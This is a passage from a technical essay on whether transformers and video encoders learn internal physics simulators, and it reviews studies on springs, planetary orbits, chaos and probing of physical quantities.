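Programmers have also built transformers that run programs by choosing the weights directly instead of training them. Tracr, an early tool for this, translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. *Loom* (2026) describes a network by Tzamos that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level format that compilers for C and many other languages can produce. The network has seven layers and hidden states of 36 numbers. The formula $12LH^2$ gives about 109,000 weights, although a hand-built network needn't have the standard proportions the formula assumes. In principle, a network like this could run a physics engine supplied as input tokens, if it supported all the operations the engine uses.

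Other designs put the program itself in the weights, which is closer to a hidden simulator. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives every line of the program its own group of attention heads, so a longer program needs a wider network. The looped transformer in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) stores the program in its weights as a string of bits. It first copies the bits into its context. A fixed set of weights then decodes and executes them, so a longer program needs more storage but not more weights to run it.

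Some projects have added such machinery to existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and one that compiles a file system. LM2 itself compiles a small trained network into a larger host model, which then reproduces the small network's calculations exactly. In *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), the added circuit increases the number of multiplications and additions by less than 0.06 percent when it runs as a separate block.

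These projects weaken step 3 of the argument from parameter counts, since they show that a language model can contain an exact general-purpose computer using very few parameters. None of them is a physics engine, though. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of compilation still handles only small programs and a limited range of operations. People chose these weights deliberately, so the projects don't show how likely training is to produce anything similar.

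### Collisions, chaos and rounding

Collisions make shortcuts hard to find because each one determines where the next will happen. After each collision, the simulation has to restart the formula for free flight from the time, place and speed of the impact.

Some collisions follow a pattern. When a ball bounces without friction between two parallel walls, its path is a straight line folded back and forth, so one formula covers any number of bounces. A ball bouncing among scattered round posts generally follows no such pattern, so a simulator has to work out the impacts one after another.

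Still, the number of impacts matters more here than the number of time steps. If a ball hits four posts in five seconds, a network needs to compute five stretches of free flight and four reflections, not 2,500 updates. That computation might fit into 32 layers, but simulating a box of tumbling gravel, with thousands of impacts in the same five seconds, almost certainly wouldn't.

Round posts also make small errors grow. Suppose the posts have a radius of 10 centimetres and stand a metre apart, and the ball hits one almost head-on, a small distance $\delta$ from the predicted point. The surface there faces a slightly different way, so the ball's new direction is off by about $2\delta/R$, where $R$ is the radius. After a metre of travel the ball is off by about $20\delta$. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes 0.02 millimetres after one collision, 0.4 after two, 8 after three and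 16 centimetres after four, when the ball may miss the next post.

This behavior is called chaos. Errors grow exponentially, roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where the rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent, so better precision keeps a prediction accurate for only a little longer. In the example with the posts, making the starting error a thousand times smaller keeps the prediction accurate for only two or three more collisions.

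Each collision uses up a little over four binary digits of precision. MuJoCo normally calculates with 53 binary digits, enough for about 12 collisions. A common 16-bit format for neural networks has 8, which isn't enough for two. A network can gain precision by spreading one quantity over several entries of its hidden state, but it would have to learn to do so.

Writing out steps also introduces rounding error. A model that writes positions to the nearest centimetre adds an error of up to 5 millimetres each time. An error of 5 millimetres grows to 10 centimetres after one collision with a post and 2 metres after two. So chain of thought gives a model the depth it needs for a long simulation but can lose precision, unless the model writes many more digits than people usually do.

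Chaos and the need for depth are different problems, though collisions often cause both. For example, a rule that doubles a number and discards the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2, is chaotic because each step doubles any error. But multiplying by $2^{2500}$ and discarding the whole part once gives the same result as 2,500 steps. This shortcut needs 2,500 binary digits of the starting number.

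No simulator can predict a chaotic scene far ahead from imprecise data, so it makes more sense to test a network on such scenes over short periods, or to check whether it gives the right range of outcomes. Duthé and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers could forecast chaotic series by feeding back their own predictions, as long as the Lyapunov exponent was low enough.

### What training finds

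The best evidence on whether training finds such shortcuts comes from systems much simpler than physics. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied automata, which have a finite number of states and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and an input. The paper proved that a transformer can follow any automaton for $T$ steps with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. In the construction, which resembles repeated squaring, the network combines neighbouring steps into two-step rules, then combines those into four-step rules, and so on, rather than working out the states in order.

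In the general construction, the network's width grows with the number of states. A ball whose height and velocity take 16 bits each has about 4.3 billion possible states, so the construction is useless for it. A network would have to exploit some regularity in the physics, as the closed form for free fall does. For example, Liu, Ash and colleagues found a construction that needs only two layers to track an object that moves left or right along a corridor and stops at the walls, however long the sequence or the corridor.

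They then trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 steps. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 percent of states right on new sequences of the same kind. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. More complicated automata needed more layers. Training was unstable. In the corridor task, some attention heads picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as the two-layer construction does.

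The learned shortcuts broke down on unfamiliar data. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. The transformers apparently counted all the 1s and then checked whether the total was even, so they made mistakes on totals that were rare in training. They also did badly on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which update a state one step at a time, had neither problem. Transformers also avoided both problems when the researchers trained them to write out each state and pay more attention to recent ones.

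For a falling ball, the elapsed time corresponds to the count. A network trained to predict the answer directly from the elapsed time could learn a formula that works for drops of up to three seconds but fails at five. A network trained to predict only the next state doesn't need the elapsed time, and if it learns the right rule, it can keep applying it for as long as its numerical precision allows. But it may instead learn to fit a curve to the recent positions, which can predict the next one just as well.

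## Whether transformers learn the law or the curve

A network that extends a planet's elliptical path and one that applies Isaac Newton's law of gravity predict the same positions until something disturbs the orbit. Astronomers moved from the first approach to the second in the seventeenth century, when Newton derived Johannes Kepler's ellipses from that law.

Three studies have looked for ways to tell whether a network has learned the law or the curve. The first, on springs, concluded that transformers use a known numerical method. The second, on planets, found that a transformer could predict orbits almost perfectly but couldn't apply Newton's law. The third traced part of that failure to how the network received its data, and produced a network whose hidden states contain the force.

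### Springs

Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers on the positions and velocities of a mass on a frictionless spring. Each of their 5,000 series had 65 entries, its own frequency $\omega$ and its own time step $\Delta t$. The network received neither number and had to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. The exact update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1} \\ v_{n+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_n \\ v_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

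This matrix is the matrix exponential $e^{A\Delta t}$, where $A$ is the matrix that turns the spring's state into its rate of change. A network that uses this method has to infer the four entries of $e^{A\Delta t}$ from the series, and can then get the next state with a single multiplication.

The researchers compared it with two approximate methods. The Taylor method described earlier has terms that include quantities such as $(A\Delta t)^3$. The linear multistep method combines several earlier states with their rates of change, and its characteristic quantity is $A\Delta t$. Both methods work well only for small steps, but a step in this data could last as long as a full oscillation.

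They trained 25 networks of different sizes and applied their four criteria to each method. The first two criteria use ordinary probes, scored by $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that the probe accounts for (1 is perfect). The other two reverse the probe, predicting a hidden state from the method's characteristic quantity. The third measures how much of the hidden state's variation this prediction explains. For the fourth, they replaced the hidden state with the prediction, which removes everything the quantity doesn't determine, and ran the remaining layers. If the network still did better than guessing, the quantity had supplied most of what those layers needed.

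| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential | Matrix exponential, with damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between probe score and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Largest share of a hidden state explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 | no result |

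The matrix exponential has the best score in every row for the frictionless spring. The other two methods also score well above zero, but that may be a side effect of the network encoding the matrix exponential. When Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone, probes for the other two quantities scored about as well as on the real ones. They also changed $\Delta t$ before computing the replacement, to see whether the network would predict as if its data had the new time step. This too worked best with the matrix exponential.

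Doing better than guessing is a weak test, but 18 of 25 looks better compared with the results on the $y = wx$ task described earlier. There the researchers tried to make every network behave as if $w$ were 0.5, which worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5 more. Some of the partial successes gave answers that fitted both 0.5 and −0.5, apparently because those networks stored the square of $w$. Replacing hidden states evidently fails often even in a very simple task, so we can infer little from the 7 spring networks that did no better than guessing.

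The results are good evidence against the two approximate methods. They are weaker evidence that the networks apply a law instead of continuing a curve. The curve here is a sine wave, and a network that fitted one would move along it by an angle of $\omega\Delta t$ at each step. To do that it would need $\cos\omega\Delta t$ and $\sin\omega\Delta t$, the same numbers that make up the matrix. So would a network that used

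$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1},$$

which is exact and needs only the cosine. Changing $\Delta t$ would shift the predictions of all of these networks. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the sine-wave solution and left it out of the comparison. They did acknowledge that the networks might combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

Springs with friction are a better test of the two possibilities. With a little friction (underdamping), the mass oscillates in shrinking swings. With a lot (overdamping), it returns slowly to rest without oscillating. The two curves have quite different formulas, yet networks trained only on underdamped springs also predicted overdamped ones after seeing some of the series. A network that fitted shrinking sine waves should have failed at this, but one that inferred a 2×2 matrix from the earlier entries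 and applied it again should succeed, because friction changes only the numbers in the matrix.

But the probes did worst on the damped series, so the best behavioural evidence for a transition rule comes from networks whose method the researchers couldn't identify. The matrix exponential explained at most 16 percent of the variation in any hidden state, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. The multistep method did about as well as the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested that the networks might use a method outside their list. The damped series also had much shorter time steps, which make approximate methods more accurate, and since the motion dies away, even a rough method eventually predicts it well.

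### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues set aside hidden states and tested what a network does with a new task. Their reasoning was that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a probe can't tell which one the network uses. Kepler and Newton would have done equally well at predicting orbits. "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks," Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*

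The transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens in all. Each system had up to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the sun's mass. The positions were a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the other half. On new systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

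They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the examples are too few to settle the matter. For orbits the test works like this:

1. Choose a random linear function of the true state, which consists of relative position, velocity and masses.
2. Compute the value of this function for 100 inputs and fine-tune a copy of the trained network on them. Fine-tuning means training a network a little further on a new task.
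3. Repeat this for 100 different functions, which gives 100 copies.
4. Run every copy on the same new inputs. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers from the copies, and inputs with different states different answers.
5. Compare the pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Two recordings, one weekly and one six-monthly, can show planets that end at the same position and velocity around equally heavy stars. Their token sequences look nothing alike, but their final states are the same. Any function of the state must therefore have the same value for both, so each copy of a network that generalises from the state should give both recordings the same answer. Because 100 examples are consistent with several functions, the test has no single correct answer and instead measures which inputs the network treats alike.

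The transformer did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted the forces well. They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. This produced five different formulas, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

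A cautious conclusion from the five formulas is that the network's force predictions follow no simple law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function of its input. The five searches produced incompatible formulas for that function, so all five are probably bad descriptions of it. Three of them don't even contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, which reads too much into the formulas.

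Asking the network for the force is also a problem, because the force on a light planet orbiting a heavy star depends on the planet's mass but the planet's path doesn't. The network therefore has almost no way to infer the force from positions, whereas the oracle was given the masses. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Two of their other results avoid it more cleanly. In the solar system test, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose joint motion reveals both masses. The search then returned $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still not Newton's law.

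So the network's failure on new tasks looks real, but the training data makes it less surprising. Vafa and colleagues left out the small pulls between planets and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Every planet in the data stayed on its ellipse, so learning the law would not have improved the predictions of a network that had already learned the curve perfectly.

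The test also can't rule out that the network computes something like the force while predicting the next position, in a form that a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't reveal. Vafa and colleagues would still count that as a failure, because they care about what a model can do with new tasks. But the test doesn't settle whether the network contains a simulator.

### Boards with the same legal moves

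Vafa and colleagues guessed that a network whose generalisations don't follow the state may instead treat two states alike if they allow the same next tokens, because training only rewards predicting the next token. They tested this on Othello, where two boards can allow the same moves even though their discs differ.

For this they used the small Othello tasks described earlier, which give each board a random label of 0 or 1, but compared pairs of different boards. Their transformer scored 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves, where a higher score means that the network distinguishes the two boards more reliably. The other four types of network they tried also scored higher on pairs with different legal moves. Something similar may happen with orbits, where a planet's next position never depends on its own mass, so training gives a network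 no reason to keep track of that mass.

Predicting moves had evidently taught the transformer a good deal about the rest of the board, however, even though its answers after only 100 examples didn't follow the board closely. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned transformers to decide which colour had more discs. The one that had learned to predict moves got 96 percent right, while one that started from random weights got 75 percent.

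### Three language models and a list of numbers

An appendix to the same paper describes a smaller version of the force test, run on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are language models. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to predict the outcome for the rest. The outcome was the strength of the force, but the prompt didn't mention forces.

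In the example prompt, the planet is at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ when the outcome is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$. Someone who guessed that the outcome follows an inverse-square law could multiply it by the squared distance, 728.3, to get a constant of 0.0212. The last position in the list is $(-20.28, -15.66)$, where the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing outcome should be about $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$. The other labelled points would confirm the guess.

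Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from any model's answers. All three models could surely have stated the law, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out 450 calculations. The test is better evidence of whether language models use what they know than of whether they contain a simulator. It covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025.

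### Continuous positions and noisy training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had failed and whether a few general changes would fix it. They first looked at how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Each token's vector starts out random, so the vectors for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn from data which bins lie close together.

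Vafa's network had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe from its token vectors to the true coordinates and got an $R^2$ of 0.86. Because the coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), that still leaves a typical error of about 11 units if the probe weighted all bins equally, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they mapped a circular orbit through the probe, it came out as a blur.

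The linear probe shows that the token vectors don't contain a simple map of the bins. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, because a network that can't compute distances can't compute a force that depends on distance. But the same network predicted the next position almost perfectly, so it must have had a usable map in some form. The map may be nonlinear, which Liu and colleagues concede is possible, or it may form in later layers. The lack of a simple map in the token vectors would make a force harder to learn, but not impossible.

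In experiments on sine waves they measured what a good linear map requires. Its error grew with the number of bins $V$ and shrank with the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, a network with eight times as many bins needs about eleven times as much data to learn an equally good map. Longer token vectors helped only up to about eight entries.

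A simpler solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that grew as the network fed its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Bins partly protect against this by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using plain coordinates outperformed those using bins at every training set size.

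But even with continuous coordinates and noisy training, a network that saw a long stretch of the orbit still didn't represent the force precisely.

### Two past positions or a hundred

The last change was to shorten the network's memory. Newton's law makes a long history unnecessary. For a short time step, the last two positions are nearly enough:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

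This is the falling-ball formula from earlier with the sun's pull in place of $g$. In units where $GM = 1$, a planet on a circular orbit moves from $(0.980, -0.199)$ to $(1, 0)$ in one step of $\Delta t = 0.2$. Without the sun's pull, the next step would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$. The pull moves it inward by 0.04, to $(0.980, 0.199)$, which is correct to three decimals.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths (the number of past positions a network can use), then probed the hidden states for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set contained the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian set described the ellipse by half its long diameter, half its short diameter, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long diameter and whose length gives the eccentricity.

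| Context length | Force, $R^2$ | Ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the networks shifted gradually from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues concluded that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long context produces a Keplerian one. One caption in the paper's appendix reverses this relation, but the text and main results agree on it.

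The network with the longer context also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, and a rough calculation supports them. If each coordinate is off by 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, then a velocity computed from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7 in each direction. The planet's speed is only about 1. With a hundred positions, the network can average out most of that noise. So a developer who chose between these networks by predictive accuracy would pick the one that represents the force less precisely.

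Liu doesn't think this makes the Keplerian network a bad world model, and points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that people can predict the path of a flying ball without knowing Newton's equations, perhaps by extending a parabola, which is just as accurate and far more efficient. That is true as long as the ball follows a parabola. The paper itself, however, speculates that only a model with the underlying law could handle situations far outside its training data. The experiments don't test this.

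### Does the two-position network use Newton's law?

A probe score of 0.999 shows that the hidden states encode the force. Liu and colleagues report no intervention, so it is unclear whether the later layers use that information. The spring study tested for this by replacing hidden states.

The setup makes the probe result easier to get than it sounds. Every orbit in the data has $GM = 1$, so the force per unit of mass depends only on position, as $-\vec r/|\vec r|^3$, and the network receives the position as input. To contain the force, its hidden states only need to include a suitable nonlinear function of two input numbers. An ordinary feed-forward layer may produce something close to one even if nothing later in the network uses it. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same shape would help test this. In the paper's favour, the network with a 100-position context also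 receives the current position but scores only about 0.9, so the short context must have made a difference, though maybe only because the network had nothing else to represent.

Some orbits also cast doubt on the idea that the network simply plugs the force into the formula above. The smallest, most elongated orbits in the data come within 0.1 units of the sun, where the pull is 100 and a time step of 0.2 is far too long. From that closest point, the formula puts the planet's next position 3.5 units from the sun, although its orbit never takes it farther than 0.9. A network that predicts such orbits well must do something more elaborate, such as taking several smaller steps internally or moving the planet along its ellipse. The force could then be one of several quantities the network uses, or a by-product.

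With $GM$ fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse together with the planet's place on it determines its position and velocity. The Newtonian and Keplerian descriptions therefore both contain the complete state, like the two descriptions of the falling ball. The probes show which description is easier to read from each network.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions if the sun's mass changes, as in the example of the halved sun, but the two-position network would fail that test too. Two positions are enough to infer the planet's velocity, but inferring the sun's mass takes at least three, because only the third shows how much the path bends. The network must therefore have $GM = 1$ built into its weights, so at best it has learned the pull of one particular sun. If the sun lost half its mass, the network would go on applying the old pull.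 In the circular example, it would move the planet inward by 0.04 when the correct distance is now 0.02.

For the same reason, the result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Their stars varied tenfold in mass, so a network that saw only two positions of a planet couldn't have predicted its orbit accurately. Liu and colleagues also tested their networks with linear probes rather than by fine-tuning them on new tasks, where the earlier network had failed. Their work does show that the format of the data and the length of the context strongly affect which quantities a transformer represents, so the earlier result doesn't establish that transformers can't represent forces.

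### Enough history to fix the state

Two positions are enough to determine the four numbers in the state of a planet orbiting a known sun. Duthé and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in single-layer transformers. They simulated two masses connected by springs, whose state also consists of four numbers. When the network was given the positions of both masses, three past moments were enough for it to reproduce the system's two frequencies. When it was given the positions of only one mass, it failed with three moments but succeeded with four.

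Duthé and colleagues' results on single springs show that a network's success can depend on the time step. In the formula $x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1}$, the first coefficient is positive if the data contain more than four readings per oscillation and negative if they contain between two and four. The second coefficient is always −1. A single attention head can't combine coefficients of opposite sign by itself, so it can handle only the sparser data. Duthé and colleagues took 25 readings a second of a stiff spring and a loose one, both of which obeyed the same law. The stiff spring oscillated about seven times a second, which gives about 3.5 readings per oscillation, and the network reproduced its motion. The loose spring oscillated half as fast, which gives about seven readings per oscillation, and the network failed to reproduce its motion.

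In another experiment, the network has to infer a hidden parameter, as it must with the mass of an unfamiliar star. Water or air flowing past a cylinder sheds a regular series of vortices. Their pattern depends on the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity. The network received a short history of the flow speed at one point and had to predict the next value. One version also received the Reynolds number. Both versions did fairly well, though the one without the Reynolds number did worse near the ends of the range of Reynolds numbers.

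The hidden states differed much more than the predictions did. In the version without the Reynolds number, the hidden states for flows with different Reynolds numbers overlapped. Duthé and colleagues then fitted a separate model to reconstruct the entire flow from the hidden state, and the error was about 70 times larger for that version. A network can therefore predict one step ahead quite accurately even when its hidden states don't distinguish physical situations that differ elsewhere in the flow. The orbit network may have had a similar problem, since it had to infer each star's mass but was trained only to predict the next position.

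A fairer test of whether a network has learned the law would give it and its comparison model the same information, then change a parameter. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) does both, using a planetary transformer about the size of Vafa's and control models that receive the same velocities and masses as input. The researchers fine-tune the network on 25 labelled forces per orbit and test it on 424 others. They also prepare pairs of test sets that differ in only one parameter, and apply the original force fit to the changed systems without refitting. A network that had learned only how force varies along familiar orbits should get worse when the parameter changes, while one that computes the force from masses and distances should not.

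## How networks trained on video and interaction represent physical quantities

The orbit networks received a planet's position as numbers. A network that learns from video receives only pixels, so it has to infer an object's position and speed before it can apply any law of motion.

A physics engine stores a ball's velocity as a few numbers in a dedicated field, and every later calculation that needs the velocity uses those numbers. Researchers call this representation factorized. In a distributed representation, the network spreads a quantity across many dimensions of its hidden state and may hold different versions of it for different tasks.

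A simulator doesn't have to be factorized. A programmer could replace the field for a ball's direction with forty numbers, each of which peaks when the ball moves in a different direction. If the engine converted these numbers back into a velocity before each step, it would compute the same trajectories. A distributed representation therefore makes a network harder to read, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a simulator.

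### A rolling ball in a video encoder

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studies two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. An encoder cuts a video into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. Both families are trained on videos with some parts hidden. In V-JEPA 2, a second network, the predictor, predicts the encoder's vectors for the hidden parts, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the missing pixels. The paper analyses only the trained encoders.

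The researchers began with pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, in which an object might vanish, a cube might turn into a cone, or a path might suddenly reverse. At every layer, they averaged the vectors over all patches and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of video apart. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were right about 50 percent of the time, which is chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 percent. It was highest in the middle layers and then declined towards the output.

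The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. That name may overstate the role of physics, because probes that detect shuffled video frames improved at the same depth, and that task depends more on temporal order than on physics. Probes for recognising photographs or counting objects showed no such jump.

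To study individual quantities, the researchers simulated 392 videos of a ball rolling at constant velocity, each two thirds of a second long, with eight directions and seven speeds. Probes could read speed from the first layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about one third of the way through the network onward. In earlier layers, information about direction was tied to particular places in the image. In later layers, a probe could often read direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

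Acceleration was also readable from the early layers, so Joseph and colleagues concluded that the encoder doesn't first have to compute a velocity. Their data can't really support this, because in the 280 videos with acceleration, a constant force pushed a ball that started from rest. The ball covers a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, which in two thirds of a second is 0.44 metres at 2 m/s² and 2.2 metres at 10 m/s². A probe could therefore recover the acceleration from the distance or the average speed. Varying the starting speed would have prevented this.

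### Five assumptions about physics engines

Joseph and colleagues compare their results with five things they would expect if the encoders worked like a physics engine:

| Assumption | Expected in the network | Found in the encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities come in stages | Acceleration derived from velocity | Acceleration readable as early as velocity |
| Cartesian coordinates | Horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction |
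| Shared variables | The same motion variables serve several tasks | Almost no overlap between direction and plausibility |
| Compact variables | Few dimensions per quantity | Dozens of dimensions for direction |
| A slot for each object | Motion readable only from particular patches | Direction readable from many patches |

They conclude that the encoders use distributed representations specific to each task, and they see this as support for critics of the idea that people have an intuitive physics engine. Some of these comparisons are weak because a real engine would fail them too. MuJoCo, for example, derives acceleration from forces, not from velocity. An engine could also use speed and direction instead of Cartesian coordinates. And when a video contains only one ball, a network with a slot for that ball may look much like one that records a single direction for the whole scene. In busier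 videos, probes for separate objects showed the same jump a third of the way through the network, but their scores were much lower.

The evidence on whether different tasks share variables comes from comparing the dimensions that probes use for each task. In layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, the probes for direction covered 136 of 1,024 dimensions. About 12.9 percent of the space used by the plausibility probes fell within those dimensions, close to the 13.3 percent expected from a random choice of 136 dimensions. This doesn't show that the model judges plausibility without using direction, because a program that checked videos against a physics engine would also store a ball's direction and the plausibility verdict in separate fields.

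A better test is to disrupt the network and see whether both abilities fail together. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches in layers about a third of the way through the network. Without blocking, the direction probe had an $R^2$ of 0.97 and the plausibility probe was right 78.3 percent of the time. Blocking attention between nearby moments lowered the direction score only to 0.83 but cut plausibility accuracy to 51.9 percent, close to chance. Blocking a shorter range in both space and time cut the direction score to 0.14 but plausibility accuracy only to 61.7 percent. Each ability can partly survive when the other is nearly gone, which is better evidence that the two tasks rely on different information. The blocking impaired both abilities far more than it impaired photograph recognition, so they probably share some attention heads.

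To count the dimensions that encode direction, the researchers trained a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction took about 40 to 50 dimensions at one third of the network's depth and up to 80 near the output. In Othello-GPT, removing the dimensions used by one probe reduced the next probe to chance. Many neurons in the encoder respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and together their preferred directions form a ring covering all directions. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the primate visual cortex. But changing the hidden state within the plane of this ring had little effect on the direction that probes decoded.

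Changing the dimensions found by a single probe also did little, leaving an average error of more than 80 degrees from the intended direction. Changing the dimensions found by many probes together was effective. In a test on new videos, doing this with 20 probes reduced the average error, as measured by a separate probe, from 83 degrees to about 12.

This is good evidence that the information is redundant, but the model may not use every copy. A physics engine could copy a ball's velocity into forty fields and use only one of them. Someone would still have to change all forty to mislead a reader who might look at any of them. The researchers judged the changes only with probes, which doesn't show which dimensions V-JEPA 2 uses. They could have tested this by passing the altered hidden states to its predictor and checking whether the forecast ball changed course.

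The study therefore describes how two kinds of encoder store motion but provides little evidence about a transition rule. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't trace a complete circuit and that their tests didn't isolate contact forces or long interactions. Video models that generate frames one after another or by diffusion may store motion differently.

### Single directions in a fluid model

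Transformers trained on physical simulations seem to represent physical quantities differently. Duthé and colleagues describe earlier work in which such models represented vorticity, the local spin of a fluid, as a single direction in the hidden state. Adding that direction while the model ran produced vortices in the predicted flow, and subtracting it suppressed them. The same method worked for diffusion, the gradual spreading of a substance or heat. Joseph and colleagues cite a similar result and suggest that whether a model forms compact variables depends on its training data and objective.

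That may be right, but the experiments differed in several ways. The fluid models received simulated physical fields, whereas the encoders received pixels, and the two were trained on different objectives. Success was also harder to achieve with the encoders, because steering a ball to a bearing of 90 degrees means hitting a particular value, while increasing vorticity only means pushing the model towards more spin. An angle also needs at least two dimensions, because 359 degrees has to lie next to 0. This requirement can't explain everything, since speed is a single number and still took 16 to 31 dimensions in V-JEPA 2.

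The two results may not conflict. If a fluid model's later layers read vorticity from one direction, changing that direction will change the forecast, even if the hidden state contains many other copies of vorticity. Researchers judged the fluid models by their forecasts, a test missing for the video encoders.

Separating the effects of data and objective requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Two studies from 2026 come close to this, but they measure whether quantities can be read from the networks and how well the networks predict, not how many dimensions a quantity takes up.

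### Hidden mass, drag and stiffness

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, varied the objective. In their simulated world, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$ change from one episode to the next without changing its appearance. The object's velocity follows

$$m\dot v = f_c - \gamma m v + f_w,$$

where $f_w$ is the force from the walls and $f_c$ the force from the finger. The finger's force is proportional to $k d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object. When nothing touches the object, the mass cancels and the speed decays as $e^{-\gamma t}$.

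The networks have about five million parameters and learn to predict their own hidden representations of the scene 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, given the finger's actions. Some networks also receive readings of touch and the finger's motion, and some must predict those readings. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes on stretches where the finger touches the object. The last row comes from a separate network trained to estimate the three quantities directly from all the sensor readings.

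| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Video | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Direct estimate from all sensors | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

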